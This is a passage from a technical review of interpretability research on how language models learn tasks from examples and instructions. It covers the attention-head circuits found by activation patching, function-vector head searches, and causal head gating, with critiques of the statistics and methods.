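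### Separating the stored class from the label

Most of the evidence comes from activation patching between twin prompts, which are identical token for token except in one kind of place.

One twin swaps "foo" and "bar" throughout, which reverses the correct answer. Another keeps every label but replaces one sentence with one from the other class, so that "foo" now follows a complaint. Gao and Gao patched the keys and the values separately at the label tokens, for the eight readers with the most selective attention. The table gives the change in the margin, in nats.

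| Twin | Whole twin | Keys only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence from the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Swapping the labels affects a head through its values, which determine what it copies, while changing a sentence affects it through its keys, which determine where it attends. So the residual stream at a label token holds both the label and the class of the preceding sentence, and the heads use the two differently.

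As a control, they replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. This changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, and no patch from the altered prompt changed it by more than 0.06. The label token may store other information about its sentence, but little besides the class affects the answer.

Gao and Gao prove that patching both keys and values at every label token in every layer reproduces the label exchange exactly in any transformer, even one with random weights, because the two inputs differ only at the label tokens. Therefore, only patches restricted to some layers, or to keys or values alone, are informative about the circuit.

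About twenty writer heads in layers 10 to 23 put the class there. Together they account for between 64 and 92 percent of the effect, but none accounts for more than 5 percent. Ablating six of them did no more harm than ablating six random heads. The evidence for the group is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single head.

The writers can only store a class that the model already represents. For instance, the models never learned to label words by their third letter, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao manually added a class signal at the matching labels and at the query, accuracy on one such task rose from 50 to 71 percent. The model learns from the prompt which label goes with which class, but it doesn't seem to learn the classes themselves there.

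### Reading the labels

Replacing the query with a sentence of the other class lowers the margin by 1.33 nats. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 account for 40 percent of that drop, while random pairs of heads from the same layers account for less than 0.05 nats. The two heads write the query's class in a form that the reader heads' query vectors can match against the stored keys.

Ablating twenty of the roughly ninety reader heads lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02.

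Much of the attention that a reader doesn't give to the labels goes to the first token of the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. The share that goes to matching labels is

share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R + e^S)

Here N is the number of labels in the prompt, and n is the number whose class matches the query. L is the attention score of a matching label and S is the attention score of the first token, both measured relative to a label that doesn't match. R is the combined weight of all other positions.

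The formula follows from the definition of softmax, but experiments are needed to tell whether L, S and R stay fixed for a given head when the prompt changes. With constants fitted on twelve-example prompts, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads. The same constants predicted the share fairly well on prompts with one label per class, with a median error of 0.07, but failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where nearly all predictions were too high. Each head seems to give a roughly fixed amount of attention to matching labels, which extra examples divide but don't increase.

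### The gate

With one example per class, the model gives the right label only about 20 percent of the time. With two per class, accuracy rises to between 60 and 80 percent, and with six per class it reaches 96 percent. The model can still retrieve a label that occurs only once if other labels in the prompt repeat, so it must be responding to the prompt as a whole.

Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels by attending from each label to its earlier copies. Later heads collect this information at the final arrow, where it forms a direction in the residual stream. Gao and Gao added that direction, at its natural strength, to prompts without repeated labels. In three strong readers, this lowered the first token's score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to a matching label. Adding a random direction of the same size changed the relative score by at most 0.2 nats.

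A hypothetical attention head shows how lowering the first token's score can shift attention to matching labels. Suppose a prompt has four labels, two of which match the query. Each matching label has a weight of 4, each non-matching label 1, and the first token 90. Ignoring other positions, the matching labels together get 8/(8 + 2 + 90), or 8 percent, of the attention. Lowering the first token's score by 3 nats divides its weight by about 20, which raises the matching labels' share to about 55 percent.

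The route from the gate to the answer is only partly known. Removing the gate's direction from the queries of twenty readers cancelled a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the margin, while removing a random direction cancelled none. The link from the repeat detectors to the answer is less certain in the other two models, SmolLM3 and Llama. Ablating the detectors shifted the gate signal in the expected direction in both, but it raised the margin by 0.90 nats in SmolLM3 and lowered it by 0.39 nats in Llama.

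Gao and Gao also trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task. The models developed a gate only when labels in prompts without repeats gave no information about the answer. This suggests that a gate forms because copying from such prompts would often give the wrong answer.

### Suppressing the latest label

Ablating 24 suppressing heads raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. The suppressing heads resemble the "cancellers" that Han-yu Wang found in Pythia, but here they have an identifiable use. The readers attend more to recent labels, and without the suppressing heads the model is biased toward whichever label came last. An ablation can therefore raise the average margin and still remove something useful.

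### Why the circuit needs so many heads

To measure the readers' contribution, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs on a twin prompt, in which one example's sentence belongs to the other class. With rare words such as "quil" as labels, switching to the twin prompt lowered the margin by 1.80 nats, and replacing only the readers' outputs lowered it by 1.08. With labels like "foo", the figures were 0.95 and 0.54. About 60 percent of the effect of changing the example's class therefore passes through these twenty readers. Later attention heads and MLP blocks relay roughly two thirds of the readers' contribution, and the rest goes directly to the output.

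No single reader is necessary, since ablating any one of them had an effect of at most 0.09 nats. Gao and Gao's explanation is that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

This can't be the whole explanation. The limit concerns what heads write directly to the output, while the readers work largely through later components. It also gives a minimum of seven heads, far fewer than ninety. And amplifying a few readers did not fully make up for losing the others, as it should have if output strength were the only problem. With seventeen of the twenty readers removed, multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only part of the loss with rare-word labels, and very little with labels like "foo". The other readers evidently carry information that those three lack.

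Large populations like this make head overlap hard to interpret. Suppose two procedures each pick 20 heads, effectively at random, from the same population of 90. On average, they would share 20²/90, or between four and five heads. Most of the heads they picked would be different, even though both procedures had sampled the same mechanism.

### The same computation with different heads

The readers are, in effect, induction heads that match on a sentence's class instead of on a token, but a standard induction test may select other heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores raised the margin by about a nat, because those heads keep the readers' attention on the first token. A researcher who used induction scores to choose which heads to ablate could conclude that induction hinders this task, even though the readers use a form of it.

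The three models follow the same broad algorithm but implement it differently. The table uses rare-word labels where labels matter.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main layers of the readers | 21–29 of 36 | 21–29 of 36 | 14–27 of 28 |
| Share of a class flip carried by twenty readers | 60% | 105% | 45% |
| Share of the readers' effect relayed by late heads and MLP blocks | 64% | 63% | None found |
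| Heads that compute the query's class | Two carry 40% | Many | Many |

(A share can exceed 100 percent because other components partly oppose the readers.)

A head's position within a layer is arbitrary, so we shouldn't expect different models to use the same numbered heads. Even retraining one architecture from a new random start changes the heads. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of small GPT-style models and matched each head to the most similar one in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns was close to 1 in an early layer but about 0.70 in a middle layer. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads.

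What a head does can also change during a single training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through training and found that some heads took over functions from others, while the models' algorithm for identifying who receives something in a sentence stayed the same.

However, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models are exceptions, because they share the same five strongest readers and the same five strongest suppressing heads, at the same layer and head numbers. Gao and Gao can't tell whether this overlap comes from initialisation, the order of the training data or the task.

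Even within one model, a search can return different circuits for the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections but worked across all the frequency groups. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The same procedure did find a real difference between copying and answering from memory in small transformers that had learned to do each after a different cue.

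Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms unless one set of components also fails to do the other's job.

### Comparison with naming capitals and changing tense

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information moves through Gemma-2-2B on five tasks, including naming capitals, forming past tenses and capitalising words. They found two main steps. In the lower layers, the model builds a representation of each example at the position of its answer, using information from earlier examples. In the upper layers, the last token collects those representations to determine the task.

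To test whether the first step needs links between examples, they kept only certain attention links and replaced the information on all the others with information from prompts of random words. On the capitals task with ten examples, the full model scored 88 percent. It scored 41 percent when it could process each example only on its own, and 80 percent when links between neighbouring examples were also allowed.

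Information about the examples takes broadly the same route here as in Gao and Gao's account. It accumulates at each example's answer or label, and heads in later layers carry it to the last token. Both accounts also include communication between examples, although in the "foo" and "bar" circuit the traced part of this communication mainly detects repeats.

They differ in how the last token uses the examples. Bakalova and colleagues took the links from the answers to the last token and replaced their keys or queries with those from another valid prompt for the same task. Accuracy barely changed. On capitals with ten examples, it went from 80 to 81 percent whether they replaced the keys or the queries. So the model wasn't selecting the examples most similar to the query, as it must for the "foo" and "bar" prompts.

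The tasks can explain this. "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris" both indicate that the model should name a capital, so it matters little which one a head attends to. But "foo" and "bar" are competing answers, and a head that attends to both equally can't favour the right one.

Earlier work on classification also found that models select labels by similarity. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* that models encode each text, merge it into its label and then copy labels whose texts resemble the query. Blocking attention from the final token to the labels in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, from 68.6 percent, while blocking random connections had almost no effect. The model still did better than with no examples, so some information from the examples must have reached the answer by another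 route.

The heads on that last link can do different things. For each of their tasks, Bakalova and colleagues found that the ten strongest function-vector heads mostly carry information from the earlier answers to the last token. The reader heads in Gao and Gao's circuit use the same link to fetch a particular label. So even if two tasks both depend on attention to earlier answers, they may not use the same heads, and those heads may not carry the same content.

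### Meaningful labels and instruction tuning

The circuit is less self-contained when the labels are familiar words. Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals and food with the words "animal" and "food", then swapped the labels. The examples and the words' meanings support the same answer when the labels are natural, but opposite answers when they are swapped. Half the sum of the margins from the two conditions therefore measures the influence of the examples, and half the difference measures that of meaning.

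Averaged over four such pairs of classes, Qwen3-4B's margin was 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with exchanged ones, so the examples contributed about 2.9 nats and the labels' meanings about 2.5. Much of the contribution from meaning comes from outside the named circuit. Ablating MLP blocks outside it lowered the margin by 3.8 nats with natural labels and by 1.1 with arbitrary ones. The suppressing heads reduce the contribution from meaning.

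With familiar labels, more reader heads also contribute to the answer. When Gao and Gao kept only the heads they had identified with arbitrary labels, examples with familiar labels retained between a quarter and just under half of their influence, depending on the model. In Qwen3-4B, adding 110 heads, for a total of 189, restored nearly all of it. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", these extra heads attend in much the same way but hardly affect the answer. A procedure that ranks heads by their effect on the answer could therefore select different heads for the same task when only the label words change.

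They then tested the same 189 heads in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. At the final arrow, they replaced the output of every head outside this set with its output on another prompt. With arbitrary labels, the margin was at least as large as in the intact model. Keeping a random set of 189 heads instead lowered it by 0.66 to 1.15 nats. With familiar words as labels, the original 189 heads preserved 79 percent of the examples' influence. Because the replacement applied only at the final arrow, it tested how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

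The study still gave the tuned model lists of solved examples and did not test instructions. Its result shows that instruction tuning left much of this circuit in place, but not that the model uses the circuit to follow instructions. An instruction such as 'label complaints "bar"' also puts a class next to a label, and the readers could conceivably use that pair. But the instruction contains no solved example and may not repeat any label, so the writers and the gate would both have to respond to a different kind of input.

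## Function vectors from instructions compared with those from examples

Researchers normally search for FV heads with example-based prompts, so their results don't show which heads a model uses to follow an instruction. Davidson and colleagues extended the search to instructions and found that the two sets of heads were mostly different, even in the same models on the same tasks. They conclude that the mechanisms for examples and instructions partly overlap but don't produce a common task representation, at least not one that function vectors can reveal.

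### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

The original FV procedure tests heads on prompts with shuffled answers. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with text that has nothing to do with the task. Their version has five steps:

1. Show solved examples of a task to Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, and ask it to write ten instructions. Do this 20 times for instructions of up to ten words and 20 times for longer ones, then remove duplicates.
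2. Try the instructions on the model under study and keep the five that give the highest accuracy on each task.
3. Collect 100 prompts that the model answers correctly, 20 for each of the five instructions. Average each head's output at the last token.
4. Replace the instruction with uninformative text, insert one head's average output, and measure the rise in the probability of the right answer. Use 25 such prompts per task.
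5. Average the rise over tasks, over short and long instructions, and over three kinds of uninformative text. Keep the top 20 heads. For any given task, the sum of their average outputs is the instruction function vector.

The table shows the three kinds of uninformative text, with examples of what replaced the instruction "Country to capital city correlation".

| Kind of text | How they chose it | Example |
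|---|---|---|
| Equally likely tokens | Draw one token at a time, each about as probable as the matching token in the real instruction | "ields Plug AD Allman" |
| Ordinary text | Take the start of a Wikipedia passage | "Critic Grace Dent has" |
| Another task's instruction | Take an instruction written for a different task | "Create a plural from this" |

All three are about as long as the real instruction and about as probable under the model. Otherwise, a head might score well just because it responds to long or surprising text.

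Davidson and colleagues studied twelve models. Eight were base and post-trained versions of Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the other four were versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Davidson and colleagues used roughly fifty tasks, including translating a word, forming its plural and picking the animal out of a list of objects. They left out six classification datasets, including sentiment, because the instructions often didn't specify the labels. Their results therefore may not apply to prompts like the "foo" and "bar" reviews.

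### What the instruction vectors do

Davidson and colleagues tested an instruction vector by adding it to the residual stream a third of the way through the model, on a prompt that contained only the query. In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. When given the instructions themselves, the post-trained Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B average 83 and 85 percent. A vector that reaches 50 percent in those models recovers a little over half of the accuracy gained from having an instruction.

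The vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models, and less well in the 1-billion-parameter models. The base Llama-3.1-8B was the clearest exception, partly because the vector was added at layer 11 of 32, while the best layer for the instruction vector in that model was 15. Using the best layer for each model raised all the scores but didn't change the overall pattern.

Davidson and colleagues tested example vectors differently from instruction vectors, on prompts with ten shuffled examples, because the search for example heads uses such prompts. Example vectors reached higher accuracy in their own test than instruction vectors did in theirs. Both were less accurate on the other's test, and instruction vectors lost more accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that task representations depend on how the prompt presents the task.

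The switched test isn't a fair comparison, though. A prompt with shuffled examples contains ten pairs, most of them wrong, such as "Japan: Santiago", and a vector has to override them. The search for example heads selects heads that can do this, while the search for instruction heads selects heads that help after irrelevant text, which contains no wrong mapping to override.

### Adding both vectors

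If the two vectors contained the same information, adding both should have about the same effect as adding one more strongly. When Davidson and colleagues added both at the same layer, accuracy was higher than with either alone in every main model except the base Llama-3.1-8B. This was a little surprising, since they had extracted the vectors separately and the vectors could have interfered with each other.

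However, adding the same vector twice sometimes worked as well as adding both, or even better, so some of the benefit of adding both must come from the stronger intervention. This happened less often when each vector was tested in the other's setting, and the effect was weaker when the best layers were used. The two vectors therefore probably contain some different information, but it's unclear how much.

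Doubling a vector is also an imperfect control for strength. If the two vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1, their sum has length √2, or about 1.4, while a doubled vector has length 2. The doubled vector is then a stronger intervention, which could make it more effective, or less effective if it exceeds the best strength. A better test would scale each single vector to the length of the sum.

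### How many heads the two searches share

Each search selects 20 heads. Davidson and colleagues found the same number of shared heads in the base and post-trained versions of each model:

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 672 | 1,024 |
| Heads that both searches select | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Expected by chance | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The paper correctly describes the two sets of heads as mostly distinct, but their overlap is ten to twelve times what chance would produce. In Llama-3.2-3B, two random sets of 20 heads would share seven or more only about once in 2.5 million draws.

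The overlap is less striking if the heads found by both searches come only from the same fifth of the heads, perhaps because only certain layers can affect the answer in this way. Random draws from that fifth would share seven or more heads about 1 percent of the time in Llama-3.2-3B, and four or more about 11 percent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence for a real overlap is therefore stronger in the smaller model.

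The shared heads tend to be in later layers, where their average outputs after examples and after instructions are also more similar than in earlier layers. This is consistent with the two kinds of prompt using different heads at first and converging later, although there are only a few shared heads to judge from. Even in the shared heads, outputs after short and long instructions resemble each other more than either resembles outputs after examples.

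### Why the instruction heads have lower scores

The top example heads have much higher scores than the top instruction heads. Among the top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 4.8 times as high for examples as for instructions in the base model, and 2.2 times as high in the post-trained version. The difference shrinks lower in the ranking, and in all four versions of OLMo-2-7B, the median score among the top 100 heads was higher for instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that when the model infers a task from instructions, the work is spread over more heads that each contribute a little.

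That is plausible, but the scores for examples and instructions aren't on the same scale. A head's score is a rise in probability, and multiplying the odds by the same factor raises a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. Suppose a head multiplies the odds of "Cairo" by 2.7. If "Cairo" starts at 10 percent, its probability rises to about 23 percent, but if it starts at 1 percent, it rises to only about 2.7 percent. Shuffled examples still make clear that the answer is a capital city, while a meaningless string doesn't, so the right answer may well start at a lower probability in the search for instruction heads. This could explain some of the difference in the size of the scores, but not why the example heads' lead shrinks further down the ranking.

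Testing one head at a time could also underestimate heads that work mainly in combination. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found combined effects of this kind between layers in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They gave the model an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", and recorded the residual stream at the instruction's last token. They then replaced the instruction with a single filler token, kept the query, and patched the recorded vectors in at that token. Patching two layers together improved the rank of the right answer by more than the sum of the improvements from patching each alone.

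Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched whole layers at the end of the instruction, while Davidson and colleagues patched single heads at the end of the prompt, so the first study's result may not apply to the second. If it does, some heads that matter for instructions would score too low to reach the top 20.

### Swapping heads and activations

The overlap counts show which heads the searches select, but not whether the heads outside the overlap could replace each other. Davidson and colleagues tested this with mixed function vectors. A function vector normally uses the same kind of prompt both to find the heads and to average their outputs. For a mixed vector, they averaged the outputs of heads found with instructions over example-based prompts, or the outputs of heads found with examples over instruction-based prompts.

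Both kinds of mixed vector were less accurate than the normal ones. But vectors built from instruction heads' outputs on example-based prompts usually lost less accuracy than those built from example heads' outputs on instruction-based prompts. The base models were an exception when tested on shuffled examples. Using the best layer for each vector made the asymmetry clearer.

The control vectors came from either the 20 heads with scores closest to zero or the 20 with the most negative scores. Vectors from the near-zero heads had no effect, and those from the negative heads left accuracy at or below the level without a vector. So the mixed vectors' effect depends on which 20 heads are used. Random heads from the same layers as the selected ones would have been a harder test.

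Davidson and colleagues also report how each set of heads scores on the other kind of prompt. The table gives the average percentage-point rise in the probability of the right answer when they insert one head's output.

| Prompts and heads | Llama-3.2-3B, base | Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, with example heads | 1.39 | 2.56 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
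| Examples, with instruction heads | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Instructions, with example heads | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Instructions, with instruction heads | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

In every model, instruction heads help more with examples than example heads help with instructions (0.29 versus 0.18 in the base Llama-3.2-3B, for instance). From this, Davidson and colleagues infer that the mechanism for instructions uses heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the mechanism for examples relies on heads that are less useful for instructions. They suggest that learning from examples is the more basic ability.

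But the comparison depends on the scale. Nearly all high scores are higher on example-based prompts, so it makes sense to compare each set of heads with the best heads for the same kind of prompt:

| | Llama-3.2-3B, base | Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction heads on examples, as a share of the example heads' score | 21% | 16% | 23% | 25% |
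| Example heads on instructions, as a share of the instruction heads' score | 50% | 37% | 33% | 28% |

The asymmetry is now reversed in all four models, although only slightly in the last. Example heads do up to half as well as the best heads for instructions, while instruction heads do at most a quarter as well as the best heads for examples.

Davidson and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that the median score over all the heads in a model is higher for instructions, so scores aren't uniformly higher for examples. But those medians are at most about a thousandth of a percentage point. They reflect the many heads that have almost no effect, so we can infer little from them about the scale of scores for the few heads that matter.

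In Llama-3.1-8B, four of the 20 instruction heads are also example heads. If those four had average scores for example heads, they alone would give the instruction heads 20 percent of the example heads' score. The table shows 23 to 25 percent, so the other 16 might add very little. Researchers would need to repeat the swap without the shared heads to find out whether the instruction mechanism uses minor heads from the example mechanism.

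The accuracy results are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on comparing head scores. But they also have a scale problem. The two mixed vectors differ in both heads and prompts, and outputs from example-based prompts may make stronger vectors whichever heads supply them. The mixed vectors do show that many of the heads carry some task information under both kinds of prompt, but they are only weak evidence about which ability is more basic.

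### Whether instruction following depends on post-training

Davidson and colleagues give another reason for considering examples more basic. They write that learning from examples appears in base models, while following instructions requires post-training. The accuracy they measured without any intervention doesn't fit this claim well. The table shows average accuracy with ten examples and with the five best instructions.

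| Model | Base, examples | Base, instructions | Post-trained, examples | Post-trained, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 74% | 58% | 80% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 71% | 79% | 83% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 82% | 77% | 84% |

Post-training made a big difference to how well Llama-2-7B followed instructions, but hardly any to how well OLMo-2-7B did. Even the base version of OLMo did better with instructions than with examples, so a base model can follow simple instructions when the wording suits it. These are best-case figures, because Davidson and colleagues picked the five instructions that worked best for each model, and a base model may do much worse with an ordinary user's wording. Some base models may also have seen many instructions in their pretraining data.

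Instruction vectors depend heavily on post-training. After pretraining, OLMo-2-7B was trained on good responses to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour the better of two responses (direct preference optimisation), and finally with reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from the model after pretraining and after each later stage. Example vectors worked at every stage. Instruction vectors worked less well in the base model, improved after supervised fine-tuning, and improved again after preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning made little difference.

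The model's accuracy at following the instructions hardly changed over those stages. It was 82 percent in the base model, 84 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 83 percent after preference optimisation. So a model can follow instructions even when its instruction vector is weak. The base model must have some way of doing so that the FV procedure doesn't fully capture. The same could be true, to a lesser extent, of the post-trained models.

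One possible explanation is that post-training concentrates information about the instruction in fewer heads, where the search can find it, but the head scores don't clearly support this. In the base OLMo-2-7B model, the top 20 example heads scored 2.1 times as high on average as the top 20 instruction heads. In the final model, they scored 2.7 times as high. If post-training had concentrated the information, this ratio should have fallen, unless the example heads' scores rose too.

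In the Llama models, post-training changed where the instruction heads are. In the base versions, heads selected only for instructions are on average several layers deeper than heads selected only for examples. In the post-trained versions, they are at nearly the same depth. But post-training didn't increase the number of shared heads or make the shared heads' outputs more alike. Davidson and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves the example heads mostly unchanged and introduces a different way to infer a task.

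Instruction vectors from post-trained models can also steer base models. Davidson and colleagues added each post-trained model's instruction vector to the corresponding base model. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, this worked much better than using the base model's own vector, and accuracy came close to that of the post-trained model with the same vector. In the two Llama-3.2 models, it had little effect or made results slightly worse.

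Where the transfer works, the later layers of the base model must already be able to turn this vector into an answer. Post-training would then mainly change how the model produces the vector. This suggests that base and post-trained models share some machinery, and perhaps that the two kinds of prompt do too, since the later layers of one model respond to both instruction vectors and example vectors. Davidson and colleagues didn't trace what happens after they add a vector, so their results leave this possibility open.

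Bigoulaeva and colleagues give post-training a different role. They conclude that the representation of an instruction selects which later circuit the model uses, and that a model needs post-training for this. They wrote 200 versions of each instruction and trained a linear classifier to identify the task from the residual stream at the instruction's last token. The classifier was more than 98 percent accurate in both base and post-trained models, so base models already represent which task an instruction describes. In the 1-billion-parameter models, they also followed the strongest attention links from that token to the answer. The heads along these paths were nearly the same for different tasks in the first layers but differed in later ones.

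The steering results suggest instead that the later layers of some base models can already use the vector before any post-training. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also had less direct evidence for the second half of their conclusion, because tracing attention links involves no intervention and shows only which heads are active. A base model that gets 82 percent of answers right by following instructions must have some way of choosing between tasks. Both accounts could still be partly true, since the tracing used much smaller models than most of those in the steering experiment.

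### How much of the difference comes from the method

Some of the mismatch between the two sets of heads probably comes from the uninformative prompts. Shuffled examples still show that there is a task, whereas random tokens and ordinary text don't. Davidson and colleagues found that random tokens and ordinary text selected similar heads, which differed somewhat from those selected with instructions for other tasks. They suggest that the first two kinds of prompt help to find heads that signal the presence of a task, while instructions for other tasks help to find heads specific to one task.

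A head that signals only "there is a question to answer" could therefore score well in the search with instructions but not in the search with examples. Averaging over all three kinds of text lets such heads into the set found with instructions. Davidson and colleagues report that the choice of text made little difference to the top heads overall, so this probably explains only a few of the mismatches. A closer comparison would put examples of another task, such as antonyms, before "Egypt:" in the search with examples, and an instruction for antonyms in the search with instructions.

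The fixed cutoff is another source of mismatch. Twenty heads are 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B but only 2 percent of those in Llama-3.1-8B, and there's no reason to expect a task representation to involve exactly 20 heads in either model. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that FV scores are very sparse, with only a few heads having a measurable effect. If so, small random differences between heads with nearly equal scores determine the last several places in a top 20. This matters most for instructions, where the scores are lower and more even.

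Because of this noise, even two searches with the same kind of prompt wouldn't select exactly the same heads. If repeating the instruction search with new queries and new instructions selected 12 of the same 20 heads, the seven heads shared between examples and instructions would look like a substantial overlap, but if the repeat selected 19, seven would look small. Davidson and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and setting once, with a single random seed. The similar results across instruction lengths and uninformative texts are reassuring, but those conditions used the same data split, and a separate repeat would show more clearly how much overlap to expect.

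The narrow range of tasks and models also limits the conclusion. Most of the tasks have answers of a word or less, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Longer instructions that set several conditions could involve still other heads, or make more use of the heads that handle examples. The search also averages each head's score over all tasks before choosing the top 20, so it could miss heads that both kinds of prompt use for only one task.

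Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method's failure to find a common task representation doesn't prove that none exists. Other methods have found more in common. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) took task vectors from text prompts and patched them into image queries in Idefics2, a model that handles both text and images. Over six tasks, vectors from instructions worked about as well as vectors from five examples, and combining the two worked well. Both kinds of vector evidently work at the same place in the model, but this doesn't show that they are alike or that the same heads produce them.

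Yang and colleagues report a much larger overlap in heads. They studied the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B and selected heads by the words their outputs decode to. On average, 73 percent of a task's heads were the same for examples and instructions. These heads are largely separate from the top 20 FV heads, so this result and the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found can both be true of the same model.

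## Switching off instruction following and example following separately

If following examples and following instructions depend on partly different heads, it should be possible to disable one and keep the other. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, did this in the post-trained Llama-3.2-3B. With one setting of the model's heads, accuracy on plurals fell from 98 percent to zero when the prompt gave an instruction, but only to 92 percent when it gave ten examples. With another setting, accuracy fell from 98 percent to zero with examples and to 21 percent with an instruction. This method adjusts all the heads together, unlike the searches for function vectors, which score heads one at a time.

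### One gate for every head

Causal head gating multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called its gate. A gate of 1 leaves the head alone, and a gate of 0 is the same as zero ablation. The model's weights stay frozen, so in Llama-3.2-3B training adjusts only 672 numbers, which takes minutes. Given prompts x and correct continuations y, training minimises

L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ log(G_h / (1 − G_h))

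The first sum runs over the dataset and is small when the gated model gives the correct text a high probability. The second sum runs over the heads and grows as their gates open. Nam and colleagues clip the second sum so that the first dominates.

The second term is needed because an open gate is ambiguous. The task may need that head, or closing the gate may make no difference, so training leaves it open. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates with λ = 0 and then continue from that point twice. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and gives G⁺, while a negative λ pushes them towards 0 and gives G⁻. A gate moves in both directions if its head doesn't matter to the task; otherwise, it resists one of the pushes.

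| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.10, for example, scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and about 0.86 for irrelevance.

Nam and colleagues checked these labels by switching heads off in order of score in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used datasets of syntax, common-sense and mathematics questions. Switching off facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, switching off interfering heads made it more likely, and switching off irrelevant heads had little effect. FV heads also had much higher facilitation scores than other heads, based on each head's highest score over ten fits.

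The method gates only attention heads, so it can't detect a difference between two abilities that lies in the MLP blocks. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) adapts the method to study why models give a false answer instead of declining, and adds a gate for each MLP block.

### Forgetting one kind of prompt and keeping the other

An ordinary fit on antonyms keeps the heads that work out the task along with the heads that produce the antonym, and it can't tell them apart. The contrastive version fits one set of gates to two datasets:

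L_contrastive(G) = L(G; prompts to retain) − L(G; prompts to forget)

This is lowest when the model does well on the first dataset and badly on the second. Nam and colleagues specify a negative λ to close gates that neither dataset needs. But the term containing λ depends only on the gates, so it cancels in the printed formula. Either the fits used a slightly different formula or they did not favour closed gates.

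Nam and colleagues used the six main tasks from Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors. The example-based prompts had ten solved pairs, and the instruction prompts had a single example and a description, such as "Given an input word, generate the word with opposite meaning". They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, leaving out each task in turn, and ran the experiment in both directions.

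On the task left out, accuracy with the forgotten kind of prompt collapsed, typically to zero. Accuracy with the retained kind held up on some tasks and not on others:

| Task left out of the fit | Instructions, after forgetting examples | Examples, after forgetting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | Robust | Robust |
| Past tense | Robust | Robust |
| Capitals | Robust | Reduced |
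| Plurals | Reduced (98% to 21%) | Robust (98% to 92%) |
| Capitalising | Reduced | Robust |
| Antonyms | Reduced | Reduced |

With the other ability switched off, example following still worked on four tasks and instruction following on three. This difference is too small to suggest that either ability is more basic, and all of these results come from one model.

The transfer to new tasks is the most persuasive part of the experiment. Gates fitted on the other five tasks, with no data on plurals, still switched off one way of learning about plurals and left the other working. So the gates must act on something that prompts of the same kind share across tasks.

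It's less clear what the failures mean. Nam and colleagues suggest that the heads that carry out a task may overlap with the heads that work out what the task is. If so, switching off example following would also make the model worse at carrying out a task it was instructed to do. But the fit used five other tasks, so it wouldn't necessarily preserve a head that only antonyms need, and accuracy on antonyms could fall even if the two abilities shared no circuitry. Comparing how much accuracy the model retains on the five fitted tasks and on antonyms would help distinguish these explanations.

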